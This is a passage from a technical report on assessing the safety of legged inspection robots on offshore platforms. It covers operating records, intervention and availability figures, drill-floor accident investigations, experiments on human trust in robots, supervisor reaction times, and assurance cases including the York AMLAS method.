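ANYbotics has begun delivering ANYmal X to customers after oil and chemical companies tested it on hundreds of missions, according to Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* (2026). Even a thousand half-hour missions would total only 500 hours.

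The company's other robots have been used far more. ANYbotics reports over 120,000 autonomous inspections a month for more than 50 customers, but these are in power, metals and materials, not in oil and gas. Each inspection is a single reading or image, not a full round. At the pace of the 2018 trial, which covered 19 points in 25 minutes, 120,000 inspections would take about 2,600 hours. At 2,600 hours a month, the whole fleet would need more than nine years to collect the 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure that would support the upper limit for SIL 1.

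Boston Dynamics has the larger fleet, with roughly 2,000 Spots operating worldwide, according to a company figure in Bloomberg (2025). If each robot made two half-hour rounds a day, the fleet would pass 300,000 hours in five months. It may therefore already have operating experience that no test programme could accumulate. To use that experience, a duty holder would need to know what went wrong in those hours, on which kind of site and with which version of the software.

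Published success figures rarely show how serious the failures were. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries (2026) report that two Spot robots in a Singapore chip factory have walked nearly 900 km since April and completed more than 90,000 inspections, with 99% of missions successful. But the companies do not define success or give the number of missions. If each mission had 30 inspection points, the robots ran about 3,000 missions and failed about 30 of them. A robot that waited in front of a closed door would count the same as one that fell down a stair.

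The figures also leave out missed defects, which are becoming harder to judge as large AI models take over the reading of instruments. Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* (2026) reports that Spot can now read gauges with Gemini Robotics, a Google AI model for robots. According to The Robot Report, Boston Dynamics is also adding Google's Gemini to its inspection software and expects it to improve reasoning and adaptability. Yet in its *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (late 2025 version), Boston Dynamics warns that the output of its AI inspection software may be wrong and that customers should verify it independently before making decisions based on it. Checking every alarm by hand would catch the false ones, but a dangerously high pressure that the software reads as normal would still be missed, because a normal reading doesn't lead to a decision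 that would prompt someone to verify it.

### Failed missions and dangerous failures

A mission failure means the robot did not complete its task, while a dangerous failure could hurt someone or damage the plant. A robot that stops on an open deck because it has lost its position has failed its mission but is probably harmless. A mission may be recorded as a success because the robot finished its round on time, even if it brushed past a worker on a ladder.

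In *Stop to Decide*, a four-legged robot completed 18 of 20 runs over a short inspection course. On one failed run it was too slow to find its guide line again near the last obstacle, and on the other it drifted until a person had to step in. It never touched a wall, but 20 runs are too few for a duty holder to rule out dangerous failures, since they are compatible with wall contact on up to 14% of runs. The drift could also be dangerous on a platform, where it could take the robot towards an open stair.

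A mission can also be counted as successful even though the robot missed leaks. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) describes three missions by a legged robot on Mount Etna. The researchers count all three as successful and report that the robot operated without human input more than 90% of the time. But it correctly located only three of the five helium sources the team had placed. On a gas platform, a robot that walked its full route but missed two of five leaks would have failed at the most important part of its job.

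A patrol robot in *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reached every planned point. The paper reports detection rates for five kinds of visual problem, from 95% for blocked fire passages to 85% for damaged facilities, but also says the robot missed fewer than 5% of problems overall. These figures conflict unless the paper counts them differently, because a robot that detects at most 95% of each kind must miss at least 5% overall. Buyers should ask for the raw counts.

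### How often people have to intervene

*The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes indoor service robots that accumulated 2,545 hours and 116 km over four deployments. Their longest run lasted 28 days, just short of the 30-day target. An earlier group of four robots, the CoBots, had covered 1,006 km in 1,279.5 hours. The STRANDS robots therefore averaged about 46 m an hour, against nearly 800 m for the CoBots. Hours in which a robot mostly stands still provide decent evidence about software crashes but little about collisions or falls.

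In *Results of the Survey* (2017), some robot developers included idle time in their average time between failures, although they were instructed to leave it out. Hardware faults were the most frequent cause of failure they reported.

The best recent record from a nuclear research site has the same difficulty but gives enough detail to work around it. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) ran a Spot robot with their own navigation software at two places in Oxfordshire, the RACE robotics test facility and the JET fusion reactor hall, where the robot also measured gamma radiation. They counted any change a person made to the system's state as an intervention, but their table of interventions leaves out minor ones, such as an extra mission or an edit to the map.

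| | RACE, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Serious interventions | 9 | 1 |
| Restarts of the whole software or hardware | 4 | 5 |
| Reported average time between interventions | 78 hours | 140 hours |
| Time on missions per intervention | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |

(For RACE, dividing 49 days by 13 interventions gives about 90 hours, not 78.)

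The reported averages count every hour on site, including nights on the charger. People had to intervene once every one to three hours of mission time. That rate is probably too harsh a measure, because not all the problems came from walking. At JET, all five restarts happened because a program sometimes shut everything down when staff reconnected to the robot. Counting reconnections would predict this fault better than counting hours, so a duty holder needs the list of causes as well as the average.

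The long stay was still worthwhile. One fault at RACE appeared only after prolonged heating had slowed the computer, and the team thinks a shorter trial might have missed it. The core navigation system caused none of the interventions at JET, which suggests that the software had improved.

Average intervention rates also hide clusters. At RACE, interventions tended to come in groups. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the supervisor intervened often, but only in some parts of the missions, and usually steered the robot for less than 20 seconds. If all the interventions on a platform happened on one wet stair, a low average for the whole route would badly understate how often the robot needed help there.

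An intervention can also hide a dangerous failure. On Etna, people took over briefly in two of the three missions to protect the equipment. Nobody knows whether the robot would have fallen without their help. It seems safest to treat each such intervention as a possible dangerous failure until someone shows that the robot would have been safe without it.

### Calculating availability

Availability is the share of time in which a robot is ready to work. If it runs for an average of U hours between failures and then needs D hours to return to service, its availability is

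$$A = \frac{U}{U + D}$$

With the 140 hours from JET, the result depends almost entirely on how quickly somebody can get the robot working again:

| Way of recovering the robot | D | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from shore | 0.5 hours | 99.6% |
| Technician on a crewed platform | 12 hours | 92% |
| Next visit to an empty platform | 2 weeks | 29% |

A robot that would be dependable on a crewed platform could therefore be nearly useless on an uncrewed one. *Maintenance Duration Estimate for a DEMO Fusion Power Plant* (2014) similarly says that an estimate of remote repair time in a future fusion plant would be far too optimistic if it left out recovery from equipment failures. Parasuraman (2015), drawing on experience at the physics laboratory CERN, notes in *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* that people may have to abandon a robot that fails in a hazardous place.

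The number of readings a duty holder receives depends on both how often the robot is available and how many inspections it completes when it is. At RACE the robot completed 673 of 730 inspections, or 92%. If it were also available only 92% of the time, the duty holder would receive about 85% of the planned readings.

High availability can conflict with safety. A robot that stops whenever it might have seen a person will miss more of its rounds than one that carries on. If a pilot rewards availability but doesn't also measure close passes, the manufacturer has a reason to make the robot less cautious.

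### Accidents with remotely controlled machines

Detailed public investigations of accidents with legged inspection robots are hard to find. The closest well-documented cases come from drill floors, where many rigs use remotely controlled machines to lift, move and screw together heavy pipes while people work nearby.

One of these machines killed a worker on the drillship *Pacific Santa Ana* in 2015. The ship stored its drill pipe upright in lengths of about 38 m, held by rows of latches. An assistant driller, working from a cabin, moved the pipe. When he commanded the latches to open, the lines representing them disappeared from his screen. *Investigation of October 20, 2015 Fatality During Pipe Handling* (2017), by the American offshore safety regulator BSEE, found that this confirmed only the command. The system could not show whether a latch was actually open.

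The crew had moved 31 lengths of pipe that day without an accident. On the 32nd, a latch with a failed seal dropped shut in the pipe's path. The machine kept pulling until the pipe bent, forced open a claw and sprang back into a worker's head. This took six to eight seconds. The worker was on his first day in the job, and his main task was to check the latches by eye and report by radio. He also had to clean the area and mark and grease the pipes, which brought him into the zone that people were supposed to avoid. The investigators named as causes the failed seal, his location, poor supervision, too many tasks for a new worker and a failure to recognise the risks.

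Inspection robots can have the same fault, as the Safe-ROS agent did when it recorded "stopped" without checking the wheels. A remote supervisor who sees "stopped" on a screen needs to know whether it means that the robot was told to stop or that it has actually stopped.

In 2017 a worker on another drillship died when the loading arm of a pipe-handling machine pinned him against a post. The gap between the arm and the post was about 8 cm. He was facing away from the machine, apparently stretching, more than ten hours into his first shift after three weeks off. A colleague was moving the machine by remote control. BSEE's *Investigation of December 2, 2017 Fatality* (2019) describes the ship's anti-collision system only as keeping machines from hitting one another. The investigators found that nobody had formally identified the gap as a hazard and that the crew had not stopped the job while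 a colleague was in a dangerous place. They also cited fatigue and incomplete training, and recommended looking into technology that detects nearby people.

The third death happened in 2020, while a crew was dismantling a riser, the large pipe between ship and seabed, ahead of two storms. A heavy hydraulic wrench jammed on a bolt. A worker used a remote-controlled winch to pull it free, and the wrench shot upwards into the man who had been operating it. BSEE's *Investigation of August 23, 2020, Pacific Khamsin Fatality* (2023) lists poor design and a lack of formal training among the causes and recommends considering a load indicator for the winch.

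In a 2013 accident on land, an iron roughneck, a machine that screws drill pipes together and apart, struck and killed a 21-year-old worker, according to the Coroners Court of Queensland's *Findings of the inquest into the death of Gareth Leo Dodunski*. Coronial's *DODUNSKI, Gareth Leo*, a computer-generated summary of the findings, reports that the driller started the machine by accident, tried to stop it and pressed the wrong button on a confusing screen. The International Association of Drilling Contractors' *Alert 13* describes a very similar death and may refer to the same one, so the two should not count as separate accidents. In an older American case, a machine crushed a spotter's head. The Minerals Management Service found that the operator had failed to confirm "all clear" when the spotter was out of sight.

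| Machine | What the person at the controls lacked |
|---|---|
| Pipe racker, 2015 | The real position of the latch |
| Pipe-handling machine, 2017 | A warning that someone was in the gap |
| Winch and wrench, 2020 | A reading of the load on the cable |
| Iron roughneck, 2013 | A stop button that was easy to find |
| Older pipe handler | A view of the spotter |

Maintenance is dangerous too. IADC (2014) describes a mechanic who started work on an iron roughneck without telling the driller, at a site where people routinely worked on hydraulic machines without cutting off their power. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 287*, the arm of a rod-handling machine moved unexpectedly and seriously injured a man reconnecting hoses. In the Energy Institute's *ST-80 cylinder failure causes lower leg fracture*, a hydraulic cylinder failed and the machine fell outwards onto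 a worker's leg. A technician freeing a jammed robot leg faces similar hazards on a smaller scale.

These machines are much heavier than an inspection robot, and they follow human commands rather than learned controllers, so the accidents can't be used to estimate how often a legged robot will hurt someone. They are better evidence of how well the safety arrangements around a robot work. In the 2015 and 2017 cases, safety depended on people staying out of a marked area, which they did not always do. A rule that the crew must keep 2 m away from the robot is likely to fail in the same way, especially at the end of a long shift.

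### Why the record is probably too favourable

Before the 2020 death, crews had met similar hazards on earlier jobs but had not passed the information on. The only earlier incident BSEE had recorded from the ship under that contract was a bruised foot. A death on a drillship brings an official investigation, but if a robot slips on a stair and misses a worker by a metre, staff may talk about it without ever reporting it. A site with 20 reported near misses may be safer than one with none, because its staff record them.

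Lessons from accidents can also come late. The coroner's findings on the fatal 2013 accident were published in August 2023, while software for inspection robots may change several times a year.

The choice of sites pushes the record in the same direction. Estrada (2026), in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*, names chip making, food and drink production, and public safety as the fields in which Spot works, with the chip maker Intel among its largest customers. Such factories tend to have level floors, good lighting and reliable networks. Suppose a robot has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours on level indoor floors and once in 100 hours on wet outdoor stairs. If it spends 95% of its time on the floors, its overall rate is

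$$\frac{0.95}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.05}{100} \approx 0.0006 \text{ per hour}$$

or about once in 1,700 hours. On a platform where it spends half its time on wet stairs, the same robot would have a dangerous failure about once in 200 hours. Nobody has to hide anything for the factory record to be wrong by a factor of more than eight.

Staff may also adjust the route until the robot succeeds. Removing gauges it cannot reach and a stair where it slipped raises its success rate without improving the robot. Customers who stop using robots drop out of the customer count, and companies have more reason to announce the start of a pilot than a disappointing end.

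A duty holder can correct some of this with its own records. The log should separate walking time from charging time, stairs from level decks and one software version from another, and should include every fall, intervention and close encounter with a person. The duty holder also has to test for missed defects deliberately, because the robot cannot report what it did not detect. The Etna team did this with its helium sources, and Staniaszek and colleagues moved objects between two missions to test whether their software would find the changes. Technicians can also keep making their rounds for the first few months. If they find 20 faults and the robot finds 15 of them, the robot is missing about a quarter of what a person would notice, although any fault that both miss will still not appear in the log.

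## Studies of people who work with robots

Operating records contain little about how people react to a robot, although several of the drill-floor deaths happened because someone stood in the wrong place or could not see what a machine was doing. A platform robot affects both the crew, who share walkways and stairs with it and usually did not ask for it, and the remote supervisors, who have to notice trouble in time.

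### What workers say they want

For *Enhancing Worker Safety in Harbors Using Quadruped Robots*, Betta, Corongiu and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at three terminals in the Port of Genoa, including safety managers, coordinators and ordinary workers. They asked about dangers at work, demonstrated a Spot robot, and then asked what such a robot could do.

The ten interviewees named 15 problems. The researchers rated eight as high priority, based on how long and how urgently people talked about them. These included chemical leaks, fires among hazardous goods and bad air in ships' holds. For all eight, the interviewees preferred a four-legged robot, but they had just watched one. For some other jobs, such as inspecting cranes, they suggested drones.

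Most interviewees were enthusiastic. A few feared for their jobs, and some doubted that a robot would be as precise as a person. The port authority's head of health and safety inspection sat in on every interview, so anyone who thought the robot was a bad idea may have kept quiet. The interviews record what people wanted after a demonstration, not how they behaved around a robot at work.

Betta and colleagues hope workers will come to see robots as a safety tool rather than a replacement, but workers have reason to fear losing their jobs. Matthias Biegl, managing director of Taurob, told Laursen that the overall idea is for robots to take over more tasks and reduce the number of people on site. A duty holder with the same plan should tell the crew.

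In the trade magazine Operations Engineer (2024), Paul Lupton describes working with Spot, a robot that inspects and cleans radioactive cells at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. Previously, two people had to enter the cells, with up to seven others involved and up to four hours of preparation for an hour's work. Lupton misses the hard work but has no complaints about doing the job from a safe place. This is one person's view, and he works remotely through the robot rather than beside it.

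Evidence of what workers do around patrol robots is mostly anecdotal. Marc Dassler of Energy Robotics told Laursen that he has hundreds of pictures of people making faces at the robots' cameras, which he takes as a sign that people are getting used to the robots. He is probably right, but people making faces at a camera are likely to be standing close to it. A rule to stay 2 m away may get harder to enforce as a crew gets more comfortable with a robot.

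### An evacuation behind an unreliable robot

People over-trust a robot when they rely on it more than its performance justifies, and under-trust it when they ignore it even though it is right. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on over-trust in an emergency.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot led 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to a conference room. The volunteers did not know the purpose of the study. The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

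While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. By the formula for failure-free trials, the result for those 13 gives 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar people would follow the robot in the same situation.

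The other 16 took part in smaller trials with different failures, including a staged breakdown. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. An inspection robot that walks to its refuge bay when the alarm sounds could also look as if it is leading the way, even though it carries no such label. Anyone who followed it would end up in a bay deliberately placed off every escape route. A regular crew knows the way to the muster area, so visitors on their first trip to a platform seem most likely to make this mistake.

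### Experiments with the opposite result

People were much less forgiving of a robot's poor performance in a virtual maze. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 235 people online for two experiments in which they had to escape the maze, with or without a robot guide. When the robot performed badly, reported trust fell by 53%, and most of those who lost trust chose not to use the robot again.

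The pilot trials for that study may be more relevant to a platform than its main experiments. Some people followed a lost robot for more than 15 minutes before they realised it had failed. Others did not understand that a robot stuck against a wall had a problem. The team left these failures out of the main experiments, so the 53% applies only to failures that people could recognise.

In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) put 480 people through a virtual office evacuation with a 40-second countdown. In half the trials, one robot led the way to an exit, and in the other half, several robots stood still and pointed. Some participants had already seen the robot take a needlessly long route, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

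| Earlier guidance | Crowd running the other way | Followed a leading robot | Followed pointing robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | 75% | 27% |
| Poor | No | 60% | 19% |
| Good | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Poor | Yes | 12% | 3% |

The crowd had more influence than the robot's earlier mistake. This is fairly reassuring for a crewed platform, where most people will be heading for the muster area, but less so for two visitors alone on an otherwise empty platform.

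*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel in real danger, a feeling that an on-screen experiment cannot create. This is plausible, but danger cannot be the whole explanation. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) summarises a study of simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. They were in no danger and had been told that the robot's advice, which was in fact random, could be wrong.

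Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot that gave explanations, even uninformative ones. Giving a platform robot a voice could therefore make workers more likely to follow its directions, even if those directions were no more reliable.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another team's physical experiment, in which a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. Across these studies, the share of people who follow a robot has ranged from almost none to everyone, depending on the set-up, so a platform's risk calculation cannot use a percentage taken from them.

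Trusting a robot too much is perhaps more likely to kill someone during routine work. The workers in Genoa wanted a robot to measure oxygen and carbon dioxide in a ship's hold before people went in. If a faulty sensor wrongly shows that the air is safe and the workers trust the reading, they will walk into air they cannot breathe, so they should still carry their own gas meters.

### Getting out of people's way

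The crew also need to be able to tell what a robot is about to do. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, asked 56 young adults, whom they recruited at two universities, to escape from a virtual hotel during a fire alarm. Each met four robots in a corridor 2.2 m wide. The participants ranked four kinds of behaviour:

| What the robots did | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
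| Pulled over to the wall or into a niche | 1.29 |
| Left in a line along the wall | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest way out, down the middle | 3.55 |

For half the participants, the corridor had niches in the walls. When the robots left along the wall instead of using the niches, people felt more delayed, even though nothing had blocked their path.

Stopping, which many robots do when they meet someone, ranked third. It would probably do worse offshore, where a stopped robot can block a narrow passage. The ranking supports marked passing places and refuge bays, but the participants sat at a computer and met the robots alone, so it doesn't show how fast sixty people would get past a robot.

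### Two people, two robots and one screen

Remote supervisors have a different problem, since they see only what the robot's cameras and sensors send them. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, tested how three control room layouts affect this problem. Sixteen students worked in pairs in a simulated nuclear power plant, and every pair tried all three layouts. One student flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find a radiation source, close a valve and rescue a dummy.

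| Layout | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Same room, shared screen | 293 s |
| Apart, shared screen | 352 s |
| Same room, separate screens | 385 s |

Pairs in the same room with a shared screen also had the fewest collisions, 0.9 per trial. When they worked apart, their score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 38 to 58. A supervisor on shore and a control-room technician on the platform are in much the same position as the separated pairs. A shared display would help them, but on these figures it would not fully replace sitting together. The intervention at the German chemical plant is consistent with this, since the robot's operators had someone from the plant beside them.

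Eight pairs are a small sample, and the simulation had no radio delay. The students were also driving the whole time, whereas a supervisor may watch an autonomous robot for weeks without touching the controls. Ian Peerless of ExRobotics told Laursen that one of the company's robots ran for six months on an unstaffed platform in South East Asia without human intervention. If that is typical, the robots are very reliable, but their supervisors will be out of practice when something goes wrong.

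### When the supervisor is too slow

Suppose a worker comes round a corner 5 m in front of a robot. The worker walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 0.5 m/s, so they meet after

$$\frac{5}{1.6 + 0.5} \approx 2.4\ \text{s}$$

The supervisor is alert and watching the right camera. The times here are assumptions, and fairly generous ones:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The picture reaches the shore | 0.3 s |
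| The supervisor notices the worker | 1.0 s |
| The supervisor decides to stop the robot | 1.5 s |
| The supervisor presses the button | 0.5 s |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.3 s |
| The robot stops | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **4.1 s** |

The robot and the worker collide 1.7 seconds before the robot would have stopped. By the formula for separation distance, the supervisor would need to see the worker when the worker is still about 8.8 m from the robot. A robot that reacts by itself in 0.2 s needs only 1.7 m. A radio link with no delay would reduce the 8.8 m only to about 7.6 m, because the supervisor spends most of the time noticing the worker and deciding what to do. If the supervisor is looking at another robot and takes ten seconds longer, the distance rises to about 30 m.

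The robot therefore has to detect people and stop without help. It should refer a decision to the supervisor only if it has somewhere safe to stand for longer than the supervisor's slowest realistic response. A robot can wait for minutes at a closed door on an open deck, but not when it starts to slip halfway up a stair, so any question for the supervisor about that stair has to come before the climb.

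Slower events can also leave a supervisor too little time to respond. Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to reach a refuge bay and finds its route blocked. If it waits 40 seconds for a supervisor to understand the situation, it has only 20 seconds left to walk. The robot should instead set off for another bay at once and let the supervisor overrule it.

### How many robots one person can watch

The Spot at the JET fusion site needed help about once in every 3.3 hours of mission time. Suppose each intervention takes ten minutes. Each robot then needs help about 5% of the time, and ten robots would keep one supervisor busy for about half of a shift, which sounds manageable. But the robots will sometimes need help at the same time:

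| Robots per supervisor | Chance that another robot also needs help when one does |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 36% |

This calculation assumes that the robots get into trouble independently, but a general alarm or a network failure affects all of them at once. If the supervisor spends 40 seconds on each, the tenth robot waits six minutes. One person can therefore supervise ten robots only if every robot can get through an alarm without the supervisor's help.

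### False alarms

A supervisor also has to decide which alerts to believe. According to Laursen, over 70% of turbine alarms in offshore wind are typically false, and these false alarms trigger unnecessary trips.

A robot that takes many readings can do much worse than that. If it checks 20 points twice a day, it takes 14,600 readings a year. If 1% of them wrongly indicate a leak, the supervisor gets 146 false alerts. If there are also five real leaks and the robot detects them all, only about 3% of the alerts are genuine. A supervisor who dismissed every alert would be right about 97% of the time but would miss every leak. Under-trust of this kind is a reasonable response to so many false alerts, so telling supervisors to be more careful is unlikely to fix it.

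If the robot took a second reading from another position before raising an alert, it would avoid many of the random errors. This would not help much with a lasting cause, such as low sun or a flare, which could produce the same error twice. The alert should also include the image or gas level that triggered it, so the supervisor can judge it without first driving the robot back.

### Volunteers and trained crews

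Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Wagner points out that volunteers know they are in an experiment. His group had mixed success when it tried to confirm its simulated results with physical robots.

A trained crew could trust a robot more or less than the students did. Crew members know the exits and practise using them, so they have less reason to follow a robot. But they may trust it more if they have watched it complete hundreds of rounds without a mistake, which no student could do in a one-hour experiment. The experiments can show what influences people, such as a crowd or a shared screen, but they cannot predict how many people on a particular platform will do the wrong thing.

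Unlike the students in the smoke, people in emergency response are often sceptical of autonomous systems, according to Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. The researchers took part in a five-day exercise with KHG, a company the German nuclear industry set up to respond to accidents with robots. They suggest introducing autonomy gradually, with an operator who stays involved while the software takes over some of the control. The paper reports on an exercise, not a controlled experiment, but the participants had a real emergency role and a training programme for it.

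### Consulting and training the crew

Crews on British installations elect safety representatives, and the duty holder must consult them on safety matters. The representatives are likely to know things about the robot's route that are not on its map, such as which stair people use as a short cut at shift change or where they leave hoses. The Genoa interviews give some idea of what consultation can add, since workers raised jobs for which the researchers' robot was the wrong machine. Consultation works best before the duty holder has fixed the route, and again after a few weeks, when the crew can describe what they have seen the robot do.

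Warnings alone seem to be weak training. The students had seen the robot fail and still followed it, and the people in the UC Merced study knew that the robot's advice could be wrong. Practice is more promising, although none of these experiments tested it. In a drill, the robot could walk to its refuge bay while the crew go to the muster area, so that they get used to leaving it alone. They could also practise getting past a broken-down robot in a narrow passage. Visitors need a short briefing before they cross the gangway that tells them not to follow the robot and never to stand below it on a stair.

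Supervisors need practice in taking over when faults are unexpected and after hours of watching a screen on which little happens. The duty holder should record how long each takeover takes and decide which tasks to give a supervisor based on the slow takeovers, not the average. Even if 29 independent, unannounced takeovers all finish in time, up to one in ten future takeovers could still come too late.

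## Assurance cases: putting the evidence before regulators and site owners

A duty holder may have trial results, a model-checking report, an explosion-protection certificate and six months of operating logs, and still have to explain how they show that the robot is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the property is safety. The platform's safety case is one example, and the case for a single robot would be a small part of it or a separate document it refers to.

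### A case for the robot on the stair

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "the robot does not endanger people on the stair". The argument is the reasoning that connects this claim to several smaller claims that together support it, and each smaller claim is supported by evidence such as a test report. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without proving them. The context identifies the robot, the software version and the stair. Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols in which claims are called "goals" and items of evidence are called "solutions". *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation.

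No evidence could support the stair claim in its absolute form, so the duty holder would claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable within the operating domain. The argument might run as follows. The robot can hurt someone on the stair by falling on them or by blocking their escape. It can fall on them only if both are on the flight at the same time. That gives four sub-claims, with invented evidence:

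| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot starts only when the flight is empty | Model checking of the start rule; detector tests with people standing, crouching and half hidden |
| People rarely step onto the flight during a climb | Camera counts at the stair with a warning light on |
| The robot rarely falls | 299 climbs on wet and dry grating without a fall |
| In an alarm, the robot clears the stair in time | Drills with each alarm signal, with and without the radio link |

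The assumptions include that the test grating was as slippery as the real one and that somebody keeps the warning light working.

Suppose the robot climbs twice a day, or 730 times a year. The trials support a fall rate of at most 1%, and the cameras show someone stepping onto the flight during 1% of climbs. Multiplying gives

$$730 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.07$$

falls a year with a person on the flight, or one in about 14 years.

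This assumes that the robot is no more likely to fall when someone is there. But the engineers kept everyone off the stair during the 299 climbs, so the robot never had to stop or turn back halfway up. If it falls in one of every five climbs that a person interrupts, the result is about 1.5 falls a year, twenty times as many. The 299 successes are compatible with either figure. Engineers could test interrupted climbs with a dummy instead of a person. Until they do, the duty holder has a strong reason to close the stair during every climb.

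### How companies build up a case

The sub-claims should come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers and people who know the site list what could go wrong, what would cause it and what would prevent it. A bow-tie diagram shows a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with protective measures in between. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes such diagrams for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. The mine-drone project in the same report also used dependent failure analysis, a search for single causes that could defeat several protections at once. On the platform, for example, a power cut might disable both the warning light on the stair and the wireless network.

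Someone other than the designer then checks the evidence. British offshore law already requires an independent, competent person to examine equipment whose failure could contribute substantially to a major accident. A robot that replaces workers' patrols for gas leaks seems more likely to fall under this requirement than one that only photographs gauges.

Offshore companies use technology qualification for equipment that no standard covers. They state what the equipment must do and in what conditions, identify the parts that are new, and concentrate their analysis and tests on how those parts could fail. On a legged robot, most of this work would be on the learned walking controller.

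*Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), from the Norwegian certification company DNV, sets out a framework for learning enough about an AI system's behaviour to be confident that it meets expectations. DNV certificates are normally valid for three to five years, but DNV warns that each new data point could invalidate an AI system's certificate. This applies most clearly to software that keeps learning after deployment. If a person detector no longer learns once deployed, its certificate is more likely to become outdated because the platform changes, for example when the crew get overalls in a new colour.

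Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Hafver (2025), in a presentation for DNV, suggests a modular assurance case when responsibilities are divided. The manufacturer could write the part about how the robot walks, and the duty holder could write the part about the stair. Someone still has to check that the parts fit together, because the manufacturer may have assumed that the stair would be empty.

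A duty holder can also give permission in stages, so that a mistake in the case does less harm. For the stair, the stages might be:

| Stage | Where the robot may go | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test stair on land, with nobody below | The agreed number of climbs without a fall |
| 2 | Platform decks, but no stairs | Reliable stops for people and good results in alarm drills |
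| 3 | The platform stair, closed during each climb | Trials of interrupted climbs with a dummy |
| 4 | The stair in shared use | Continued records of falls and close encounters |

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on what the robot replaces. According to *Verifying Autonomy for Offshore Renewable Energy Applications* (MacDonald, van Stappen and colleagues, 2022), wind farm owners want at least as much confidence in a remotely operated service as they get from human checks. A duty holder can make that comparison only if it knows how many faults its technicians miss.

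### York's guidance for learned components

These general methods leave open how to argue that a trained network is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this at the University of York. It has six stages, and each ends with a written argument. Together, the arguments form the safety case for the learned component. For the robot's person detector, the stages would be:

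| Stage | Work on the person detector | What it produces, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the detector must do to keep people on the stair safe | Safety requirements for the detector |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable targets for accuracy and for coping with changed conditions | Targets for the network, and a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect images of people on stairs | Data requirements with reasons, three separate data sets, a log and a check of the data |
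| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it during development | The trained network and its test results |
| 5. Verification | Test it on the data set kept apart from development | Results for each target |
| 6. Deployment | Install it in the robot and test the two together | Integration test results |

Engineers may have to return to an earlier stage. If the detector misses crouching people in stage 5, the cause may be images missing from stage 3 or a requirement left out of stage 2.

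Stage 2 is harder than it looks. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Its detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames where one is within 80 m, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. They then replace these three requirements with one combined score, which must reach 0.90 across 1,728 combinations of different levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

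If engineers average the 95% over all signs, a detector could pass by finding 19 of 20 signs in every frame and always missing the same one. A detector used on a stair might similarly pass while missing anyone who is crouching. Paterson and colleagues note that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, although their example relies on one combined score. A duty holder should ask for separate results for each posture and lighting condition.

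In stage 3, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure model whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%), although doctors would also use it for women. The labels also matter. In another medical study they cite, a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

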